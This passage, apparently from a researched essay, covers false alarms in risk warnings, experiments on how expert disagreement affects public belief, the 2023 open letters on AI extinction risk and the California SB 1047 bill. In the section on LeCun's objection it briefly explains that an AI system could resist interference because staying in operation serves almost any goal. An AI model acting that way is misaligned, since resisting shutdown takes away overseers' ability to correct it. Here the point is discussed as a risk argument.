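The other three false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

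The figure is too weak to support that conclusion. The reviewers upheld four of 88 complaints about over-regulation, but nobody knows how many warnings the critics chose their examples from. Setting aside the undecided cases and other categories leaves 28 real risks and four false ones, or one false alarm in eight. The definition also excludes the MMR scare, which was plainly a false alarm, because no government acted on it. Hansen and Tickner even write that suspicion fell on a mercury preservative, but MMR has never contained one.

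Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a more basic objection to an earlier version of the review. He argued that it classed risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Such a method could miss false alarms no matter how many there were. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could try.

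The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different result by starting from warnings instead of complaints. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he took 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. The false alarm rate was 42%, although his list contains only warnings that became controversial. Together, the two studies suggest that false alarms are common enough to take seriously, but they don't give a rate that anyone could apply to a new warning.

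The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on what people give up or do because of it. Shoppers who gave up spray cans in 1975 would have lost very little if the chemists had been wrong about ozone, whereas parents who refused MMR exposed their own children and others to measles. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated about 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing disease in roughly one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000. President Ford's expert advisers had voted unanimously for the programme, so a false alarm can happen even when experts agree.

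### Signs available at the time

A parent in 1998 could not have known about the lawyers' money or the false statements in the paper. The source would not have aroused suspicion either, since the warning came from a London teaching hospital and a famous journal, and Mazur found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution. He also found that heavy promotion did not indicate whether a warning was true. Carl Sagan had promoted nuclear winter with a public relations firm, and the danger he described is still under serious study.

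The evidence was a better guide. Doll and Hill had compared their lung cancer patients with similar patients who did not have the disease. Wakefield and colleagues had 12 children and no comparison group. Molina and Rowland also had no observed harm to report when they warned about the ozone layer, but they could point to chemical reactions that other laboratories had measured. Wakefield and colleagues suggested that substances leaking from a damaged gut might affect the brain, but they did not show that the vaccine had damaged anyone's gut.

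Other experts also responded differently when asked. The National Academy of Sciences supported the ozone theory within two years. Britain's Medical Research Council convened a panel of specialists within a month of the MMR paper, and they saw no reason to change the vaccination programme. A cautious parent might have discounted that as official reassurance, especially after the beef scandal. By the end of 1999 there was less reason for doubt, because Taylor's team had looked for the rise in autism that, according to Wakefield's paper, might follow the vaccine's introduction, and had not found it.

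## What experiments show about telling people that experts disagree

After months of news coverage that presented scientists and worried parents as opposing sides, about half of the British public thought the evidence on MMR was evenly balanced. The coverage may well have misled them, but surveys alone cannot prove it, because people choose their own news. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read either that experts agree or that they disagree. Most such experiments have dealt with climate change, health or food, and very few with AI.

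### The gateway belief model

The best-known theory in this research, the gateway belief model, starts with perceived consensus, the share of experts a person thinks agree on a claim. Suppose someone thinks two-thirds of climate scientists believe people are causing global warming, and then reads that the figure is 97%. According to the model, she would first raise her estimate. She would then become more worried and more convinced that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, which would make her more willing to support action. Frank Luntz's 2002 memo to Republicans relied on a similar idea.

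The early evidence for the model was correlational. In surveys, people who thought scientists agreed also tended to support climate policy, but either view could have come first, since someone who dislikes a policy has a reason to doubt the experts behind it. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) made this criticism of earlier work in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* and tried to address it with an experiment on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered the same questions at the beginning and end of an online survey. In between, some saw one of several versions of the 97% message, while a control group did not.

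The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. Its effect shrank at each later step. On scales from 0 to 100, each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that people cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. The two beliefs also added to worry, by 0.07 and 0.13 for each point. The total for worry is therefore about

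0.07 + (0.12 × 0.07) + (0.15 × 0.13) ≈ 0.10.

Each point of either belief went with 0.08 points more support for action, and each point of worry with 0.19 points more. The total for support is about

(0.12 × 0.08) + (0.15 × 0.08) + (0.10 × 0.19) ≈ 0.04.

Multiplying both totals by 12.8 gives roughly 1.3 points more worry and half a point more support, on scales of 100.

The experiment also does not show whether increased worry caused the change in support. It randomly assigned who saw the message, but not whose worry increased, so the link between worry and support is still a correlation between two changes that people reported in the same sitting.

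van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans. They hid its purpose among questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and Star Wars. They concede that the later links remain unproven, because someone would have to run separate experiments that changed people's beliefs or worry directly. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, a team that also included van der Linden, then tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries.

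Both teams report their results as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of the 97% message on | United States, 6,301 people | 27 countries, 10,527 people |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening or that people cause it | 0.14 and 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
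| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | No direct effect |

In the 27 countries, the message may have had no effect on worry, since the margin of error includes zero. Većkalov and colleagues also tested a stronger message, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, but it worked no better than the original.

The large effects in the first row partly reflect memory, because someone who has just read "97%" can repeat the number when asked what percentage of scientists agree. The other rows are a better guide to whether the message persuaded anyone, and those effects are small. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that the message is only one sentence long and doesn't mention policy, and that small shifts can decide close votes. The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects that campaigners have publicised the consensus for years without much visible result. Van der Linden's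 group answers that misinformation has cancelled out much of the effect, and that public awareness of the consensus has been rising since 2010.

Of the three researchers who wrote the replication, two work at university centres for climate communication, and all three recommend telling the public about the consensus. Their results still give little reason to expect that this alone will do much for policy.

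The experiments are more encouraging about party division. American conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, partly because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76%. Kahan's theory had predicted that conservatives would resist the message and that the two sides would move further apart. Većkalov and colleagues also found the message more effective among people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists. Hearing what scientists think does not seem to divide the parties, although hearing it from a rival party's politicians can.

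### When fewer experts agree

Nobody who warns about AI can honestly say that 97% of experts agree it poses a risk of extinction. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) examined how different levels of expert agreement affect belief in climate change. They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people are changing the climate, and each person said how strongly they would believe it at each level.

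In the control group of 847 people, belief rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists. At that rate, learning that 75% of scientists agree instead of 97% would lower belief by about five points out of 100. A second sample of 521 people reacted about twice as strongly. On average, people responded gradually to the level of agreement and showed no sign of ignoring experts who were less than unanimous. The design may exaggerate the response, though, because participants could see that only the percentage changed.

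About a quarter of the control group believed less as agreement rose. Orchinik and colleagues attribute this to what people infer about the scientists. A field may agree because its members are good at finding the truth, or because they share a bias and keep critics out. Participants who took agreement as a sign of skill tended to become more convinced. A paragraph on the long history of climate science also raised belief by about two points, regardless of the level of agreement people were considering.

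In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*) found that reading about even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen took this to mean that the public assumes nearly all scientists agree unless told otherwise.

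That inference fits badly with the climate experiments. Before seeing any message, Americans in those experiments guessed that about 67% of climate scientists agreed. Perhaps people who read nothing about a debate don't think about whether there is one. If so, even a message that 98% of experts agree might remind them that some don't.

Trust also seems to matter. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, report that greater agreement raised support in Aklin and Urpelainen's work only among people who already trusted scientists. Among people who did not, it lowered support, possibly because it looked like collusion. (They count two experiments and 3,331 participants in the paper, while its abstract mentions one experiment with 1,000.)

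### Disagreement, error ranges and gaps in knowledge

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications containing 68 experiments, with nearly 39,000 participants. They distinguish four ways a message can present science as uncertain. Consensus uncertainty means that experts or studies disagree. Technical uncertainty means that an estimate comes with a range or a probability, such as a rise in sea level of 7 to 15 centimetres. The other two are a gap in knowledge and the general point that any scientific finding may change later.

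Sorting the experiments this way explained results that had seemed contradictory. Most of the harm to a message's credibility, or to people's belief in it, came from consensus uncertainty, which had negative effects in 17 of the publications. Gustafson and Rice write that consensus uncertainty never had a positive effect and technical uncertainty never had a negative one, but their own list contains an exception to each claim. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, a range of estimates made people trust the source more but think it less expert.

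Some of the 17 negative results are also less damaging than they sound. In several, the only clear effect was that people thought scientists were less certain, which is close to what the researchers had just told them. In two of these experiments, which dealt with misleading claims about climate science, warning people about the misinformation in advance could remove the effect. Campaigners could not honestly use such a warning against a real dispute such as the one over AI.

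*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) calculated average effects from 43 articles. Telling people that experts disagree ("consensus uncertainty") had an average effect of d = −0.12 on their attitudes, including their beliefs about the subject. This estimate comes from only ten studies, and its margin of error runs from −0.25 almost to zero. Disagreement had no significant effect on how credible people found the message or its source.

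To see what −0.12 means, suppose that belief in a warning follows a bell curve and that half the public is convinced enough to, say, support a new law. If everyone's belief falls by 0.12 standard deviations, about 45% are still convinced enough. At the pessimistic end of the margin of error, 40% are. A five-point loss could decide a referendum, but it would not explain why the public ignored a warning altogether. However, these experiments mostly measure the effect of one short message. Tobacco companies and oil interests repeated theirs for decades, which could have a larger effect.

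The two reviews conflict on technical uncertainty. Guo and colleagues found that error ranges made attitudes slightly less favorable (d = −0.15, averaged over three studies), whereas Gustafson and Rice list three publications in which ranges or probabilities improved attitudes. There isn't much evidence on either side. The reviews are closer on credibility, where Guo and colleagues found no significant effect.

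In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked only at trust. They found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on it across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they show little about how the public would treat a well-known scientist. Still, an expert who admits to being unsure probably loses little trust.

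Whoever reports the evidence can often choose whether to present it as an error range or a dispute. A journalist could describe the spread of answers on extinction in the AI Impacts survey as a wide margin of uncertainty or as a dispute among experts. Describing it as uncertainty would probably weaken the warning less, but it would also hide that some of the disagreement comes from two different views of what AI is.

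The effect of hearing about disagreement also depends on what people would have heard otherwise. Gustafson and Rice included only experiments that compared a claim presented with uncertainty to a similar claim presented without it. Disagreement tends to weaken whichever claim the message makes, so in experiments on vaccines it made people doubt that a vaccine was safe. Most people who hear that AI researchers are divided over extinction have not previously heard that the researchers agree. Some will have thought of the risk as science fiction, and learning that there is a serious dispute about it could make them worry more. The averages from the reviews cannot rule this out.

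### Testing the arguments about AI

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people are randomly told either that AI experts agree about a risk or that they are divided. The nearest evidence comes from a poll that its organisers call "small and scrappy", described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The group asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. One argument, used as a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

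In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. AI experts' views were similarly hard to change when Field gave them short passages to read.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at changing people's estimates, behind even the one about music. AI Impacts found this interesting because people often cite expert opinion to justify concern about extinction. But the result may have little to do with disagreement. A reader who commented on the poll pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Respondents had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so many may have lowered their estimates after learning that experts were less worried than they were. With eleven arguments and 500 people, each argument also had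 only about 45 readers, too few for a reliable ranking.

An earlier round unintentionally came closer to testing disagreement. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the group removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This suggests that people who see a warning together with replies to it may end up less worried than before. But the rounds had different participants, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments.

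### Jobs and children before extinction

A warning may also fail because of its subject, whatever experts think of it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose which made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition.

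Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children came second, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives. They address an obvious counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, by arguing that many of its viewers could still remember bombed cities.

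The researchers are campaigners who say openly that they want to mobilise the public. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no reason to want that theme to fail, but the result suits the strategy they recommend. The method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could have come last by a small margin, and jobs could have come first even if none of the messages would have made anyone sign a petition. Nobody measured what participants did afterwards. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

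Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Some rules could do both, such as requirements to test powerful systems before release. But a government could respond to worry about jobs with retraining schemes, and to worry about children with age limits for chatbots, without addressing loss of control. Similarly, the test ban treaty dealt with the fallout that parents feared but didn't stop the arms race.

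A survey at Harvard gives more hope for direct argument about extinction, at least among people willing to listen to an hour of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was helping to measure his own success as an advocate. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him on stage.

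About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The rise in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

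The audience already took AI risk unusually seriously. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers who changed their estimates raised them despite hearing objections, whereas most people who changed their estimates after reading AI Impacts' lists of counterarguments lowered them. One possible reason is that Soares was there to answer the objections, while the counterarguments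 in the lists went unanswered. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions only at the end of the event, so their survey cannot show whether the newcomers were still as worried a month later.

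## The two open letters on AI risk in 2023

In the spring of 2023, two non-profits published open letters about AI, ten weeks apart. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked companies to stop training their most advanced systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with no specific demand. Several of the best-known AI researchers signed both.

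### A pause and a sentence

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also proposed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, outside audits, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm.

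Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May and eventually 31,810, but no leading company paused. Some supposed signatories denied signing. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that someone had shared the letter online before its release and people had maliciously added false names. It also concedes that the genuine signatories did not all agree with the letter.

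Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 37 signatories of the letter calling for a pause why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that they summarised for Communications of the ACM, they found that many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and that existential risk was often not their main concern. All of them thought that companies were releasing powerful systems too fast and with too little testing. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to hurry regulators along. The 37 may not be typical, but their answers show that signing a letter with a precise demand is weak evidence of support for that demand.

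The second letter originated with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers had feared that raising it would harm their careers. The 22-word letter came out on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

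The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few people from those companies had signed the March letter. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and neither did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

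Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction this century, and wants more research, could sign the May statement. So could someone who expects extinction within ten years and wants to close AI laboratories, or someone who worries mainly about terrorists using AI to design a virus. Signers had to agree only that a catastrophe is possible (the first of the four questions that experts dispute) and that preventing one matters.

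This was deliberate. In the New York Times report *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long menu of policies "dilutes the message". Hendrycks also wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of researchers were worried. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the aim was to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise.

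### What the short version gave up

Two days after the statement appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He explained that he had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, thought all three belonged in the same category, and paid too little attention to the word "extinction". The headlines surprised him. Readers who saw 350 names under a warning of extinction could not tell how many signatories had read it as he did.

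The May statement also contained no policy proposals for officials to adopt. The signatories had left proposals out so that more people would sign, but a policy window is of little use without one ready. A minister could endorse the statement in a speech without promising to do anything.

The March letter did make a proposal, but opponents could easily ridicule it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was glad it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (October 2025), he writes that he now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He believes it weakened the May statement, because critics have used the March letter for years to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

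The statement that prompted his essay, from the Future of Life Institute, was a compromise between the two approaches. It called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 32,000 people signed within days, including the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of such a ban "would not feel nice to sign". Supporters replied that people have often agreed on a principle, such as banning child labour, before settling the details.

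### What the newspapers covered

The effect of either letter on public attention is hard to measure because so much else happened at the same time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people were using it by the time of the March letter. In the ten weeks between the letters, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for shutting down AI development, and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Google searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly that spring and then fell back, but nobody can say how much of the rise the letters caused.

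*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news stories from before and after ChatGPT's release. Language about danger rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19% of the themes the researchers counted, and the language of warning roughly tripled. The letters presumably contributed, since they were warnings and newspapers reported them widely. But a comparison split at ChatGPT's release cannot separate the letters' effect from the chatbot's.

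Extinction was still a minor part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of North American coverage of AI's harms and 9.0% of European coverage, while half of the North American coverage dealt with broader harms to society. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to sort 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The category covering AI systems' failures and dangerous abilities was not among the leading ones. Within it, right-leaning American outlets tended to stress extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about chatbots' weak safeguards. This comparison is based on examples, without separate counts, but it suggests that partisan differences in coverage had begun to appear.

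The closest study of agenda-setting comes from Sweden. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers for opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and judged 74 to be really about it. Three readers sorted these by main argument. Thirty-one dealt with short-term risks such as bias, 11 with long-term or existential risks, and 32 with no risk. The number of articles began to rise in January 2023, before either letter, and articles on short-term risks increased most.

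Academics wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. None was by a computer scientist or a politician. One of the 11, published on 18 February, a month before the March letter, accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Less than a week later, the same newspaper published a reply under a headline to the effect that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. One of the researchers who later conducted the study co-wrote that reply, and her colleagues classified it. Swedes were therefore already debating AI risk before the letters started that debate elsewhere.

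Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, led the debate. Their sample is small and includes only what editors agreed to print. But the finding fits the pattern of earlier warnings, in which specialists put a risk on the media agenda well before officials were ready to discuss it.

### What the polls found

In its press release for the May statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The statement cannot have caused this, because the poll came first. The Pew Research Center asked a broader question about the growing use of AI in daily life, and the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. GPT-4 was released and ChatGPT spread during the same period as both letters, so it is unclear how much of the rise, if any, the letters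 caused.

The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the May statement, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. In this sample, 31% disagreed. Researchers sorted the reasons given by those who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
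|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Disagreement among experts is not on the list of reasons people gave for rejecting the warning. It may have influenced some of them anyway, since people do not always know why they hold an opinion, but few seem to have rejected the warning because they had heard that LeCun did. Many objected to ranking AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, the comparison that had persuaded Schneier to sign, and climate change often came up as a more urgent problem. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% to 28%).

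These polls measure concern, so the 59% says little about salience.

### What governments did

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) said the institute's letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, cited the letter when urging governments to adopt ethical rules for AI. But the European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, and politicians in many countries had started asking about chatbots as soon as their voters began using them.

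Officials had also begun to talk about extinction before the May statement. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted in a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that 10 Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. A week later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit that took place at Bletchley Park in November. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three of the summit's four discussions of risks covered subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth covered harm to democracy, rights and fairness.

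The clearest sign of the May statement's influence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril points out that she went on to praise the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. The reporting rule resembles the March letter's proposal to track large computing facilities, although other specialists had proposed similar measures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

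The chatbots probably account for most of the increase in attention, since they explain why Swedish editors, American voters and European officials all became interested within a few months. The letters had more influence on what people discussed once they were paying attention. Because so many eminent people had signed the letters, a minister could raise the subject of extinction without sounding eccentric.

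### The objection that the danger is implausible

LeCun thinks that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He argues that people want power because they evolved in competition with one another, and that a machine will have only the goals its designers give it. He also thinks it is too early to worry about the safety of human-level AI, because nobody yet knows how to build it. In the summer of 2023 he compared this to asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet existed, how to make one safe. Engineers later made jets very safe by improving real designs. Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected many of the signatories but did not see how AI could cause extinction.

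Part of the reply is that designers do not fully choose their systems' goals. Krueger told the Canadian committee that developers train AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, and can give them goals only approximately. A system could also resist interference without a humanlike desire for power, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The jet comparison also has a weakness, because engineers learned a great deal from crashes and could try again after each one.

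LeCun may still be right that a better kind of AI will be easier to control. His argument is reassuring only if companies wait for that design before building something dangerous with the present one. Companies have not waited, and AI has become much more capable since 2023. The website of the German magazine Der Spiegel ended its report on the May statement with a paragraph on LeCun's dissent. The report covered a real dispute fairly, but gave no indication of how many researchers were on each side.

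### The objection that it distracts from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers to account, said that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately. A June 2023 editorial in Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity hindered effective regulation of the harm AI was already doing.

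Lazar and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument. They wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories seemed to think runaway AI was some way off and needed a further scientific advance. They argued that existing systems were already causing harm, and that people misusing AI were likely to do serious damage long before any system acted on its own. They added that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres. Legislators and newspapers have limited time, as Hilgartner and Bosk stressed, so the time they give to a distant danger may leave less for a present one.

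Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the participants lived in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third group read about benefits.

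The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk. This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the version of the argument that relies on limited time, because they measured concern, and people can worry about two things at once. But a parliamentary committee has to choose which topics get a hearing, and an experiment with headlines cannot show what it will choose.

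There is some evidence that present harms kept getting attention after the letters. Biden's order covered them at length, and Joy Buolamwini, a leading critic of biased AI who had warned that talk of extinction was taking up legislators' attention, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for prominent critics of present harms and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. Nobody knows what would have happened without the letters, and critics can point to the Bletchley summit, where one discussion in four was about present harms. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national laws were better placed to deal with present harms.

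### The objection that it serves the companies

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts the AI companies with the cigarette makers of 1953, who asked for more research into a known harm. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to harms that have not happened. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and implied that only the people who had built such dangerous systems could manage them. Musk signed the March letter but founded his own AI company the same month.

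Some facts fit this account. Roose reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported government licences for makers of advanced models. Lazar and colleagues feared that such rules would entrench the leading companies. Fear of extinction can also work as advertising, since it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

However, Kayser-Bril has no evidence like the tobacco companies' internal memos, and he thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than secretly agreed on it. He also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but an academic proposed it and a non-profit published it. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he had no AI products to protect from regulation at the time.

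Talk of extinction was probably not an industry strategy, because otherwise more of the industry would have joined in. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos have dismissed the idea of extinction, and in June 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Altman became more cheerful as his company grew, and said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct. Companies that wanted to frighten governments into protecting them would have had little reason to tone down the warnings just as governments began to act.

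The executives who signed the statement may not have been sincere, and even a sincere warning could also have served their interests. Altman could have believed that AI might kill everyone and also have preferred rules that suited OpenAI. His motives do not affect whether the danger is real, and Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company to protect, gave the same warning. The executives' signatures helped put the statement on front pages, but they also gave its critics their best reason to distrust it.

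## The fight over AI safety bills, from California in 2024 to New York in 2026

In 2018, when few politicians had heard of superintelligence, Seth Baum predicted that companies might one day use honest scepticism about it for political ends. He saw only hints of this at the time. The sceptics were not buying advertisements, and most of the argument took place politely in academic journals. Industries generally campaign to spread doubt when regulation threatens their profits, and it was still unclear how profitable advanced AI would be.

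Baum thought such a campaign could work even better than the tobacco companies' had. Doctors outside the industry had studied cigarettes, but many of the people who understand AI best also build it. Plenty of computer scientists already doubted talk of superhuman machines, so a company could quote them without paying them. The argument could also go on almost indefinitely, since nobody can safely test whether a machine would cause a catastrophe. Some of the companies also ran the search engines and social networks where people get their news. Baum also considered the opposite tactic, in which companies try to avoid regulation by expressing concern about AI so that they look responsible.

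By 2024 investors were pouring money into AI, and a bill in California gave the companies something to fight.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train, which was probably more than any model then on the market had taken. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut it down. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

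Those duties were mostly procedural. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

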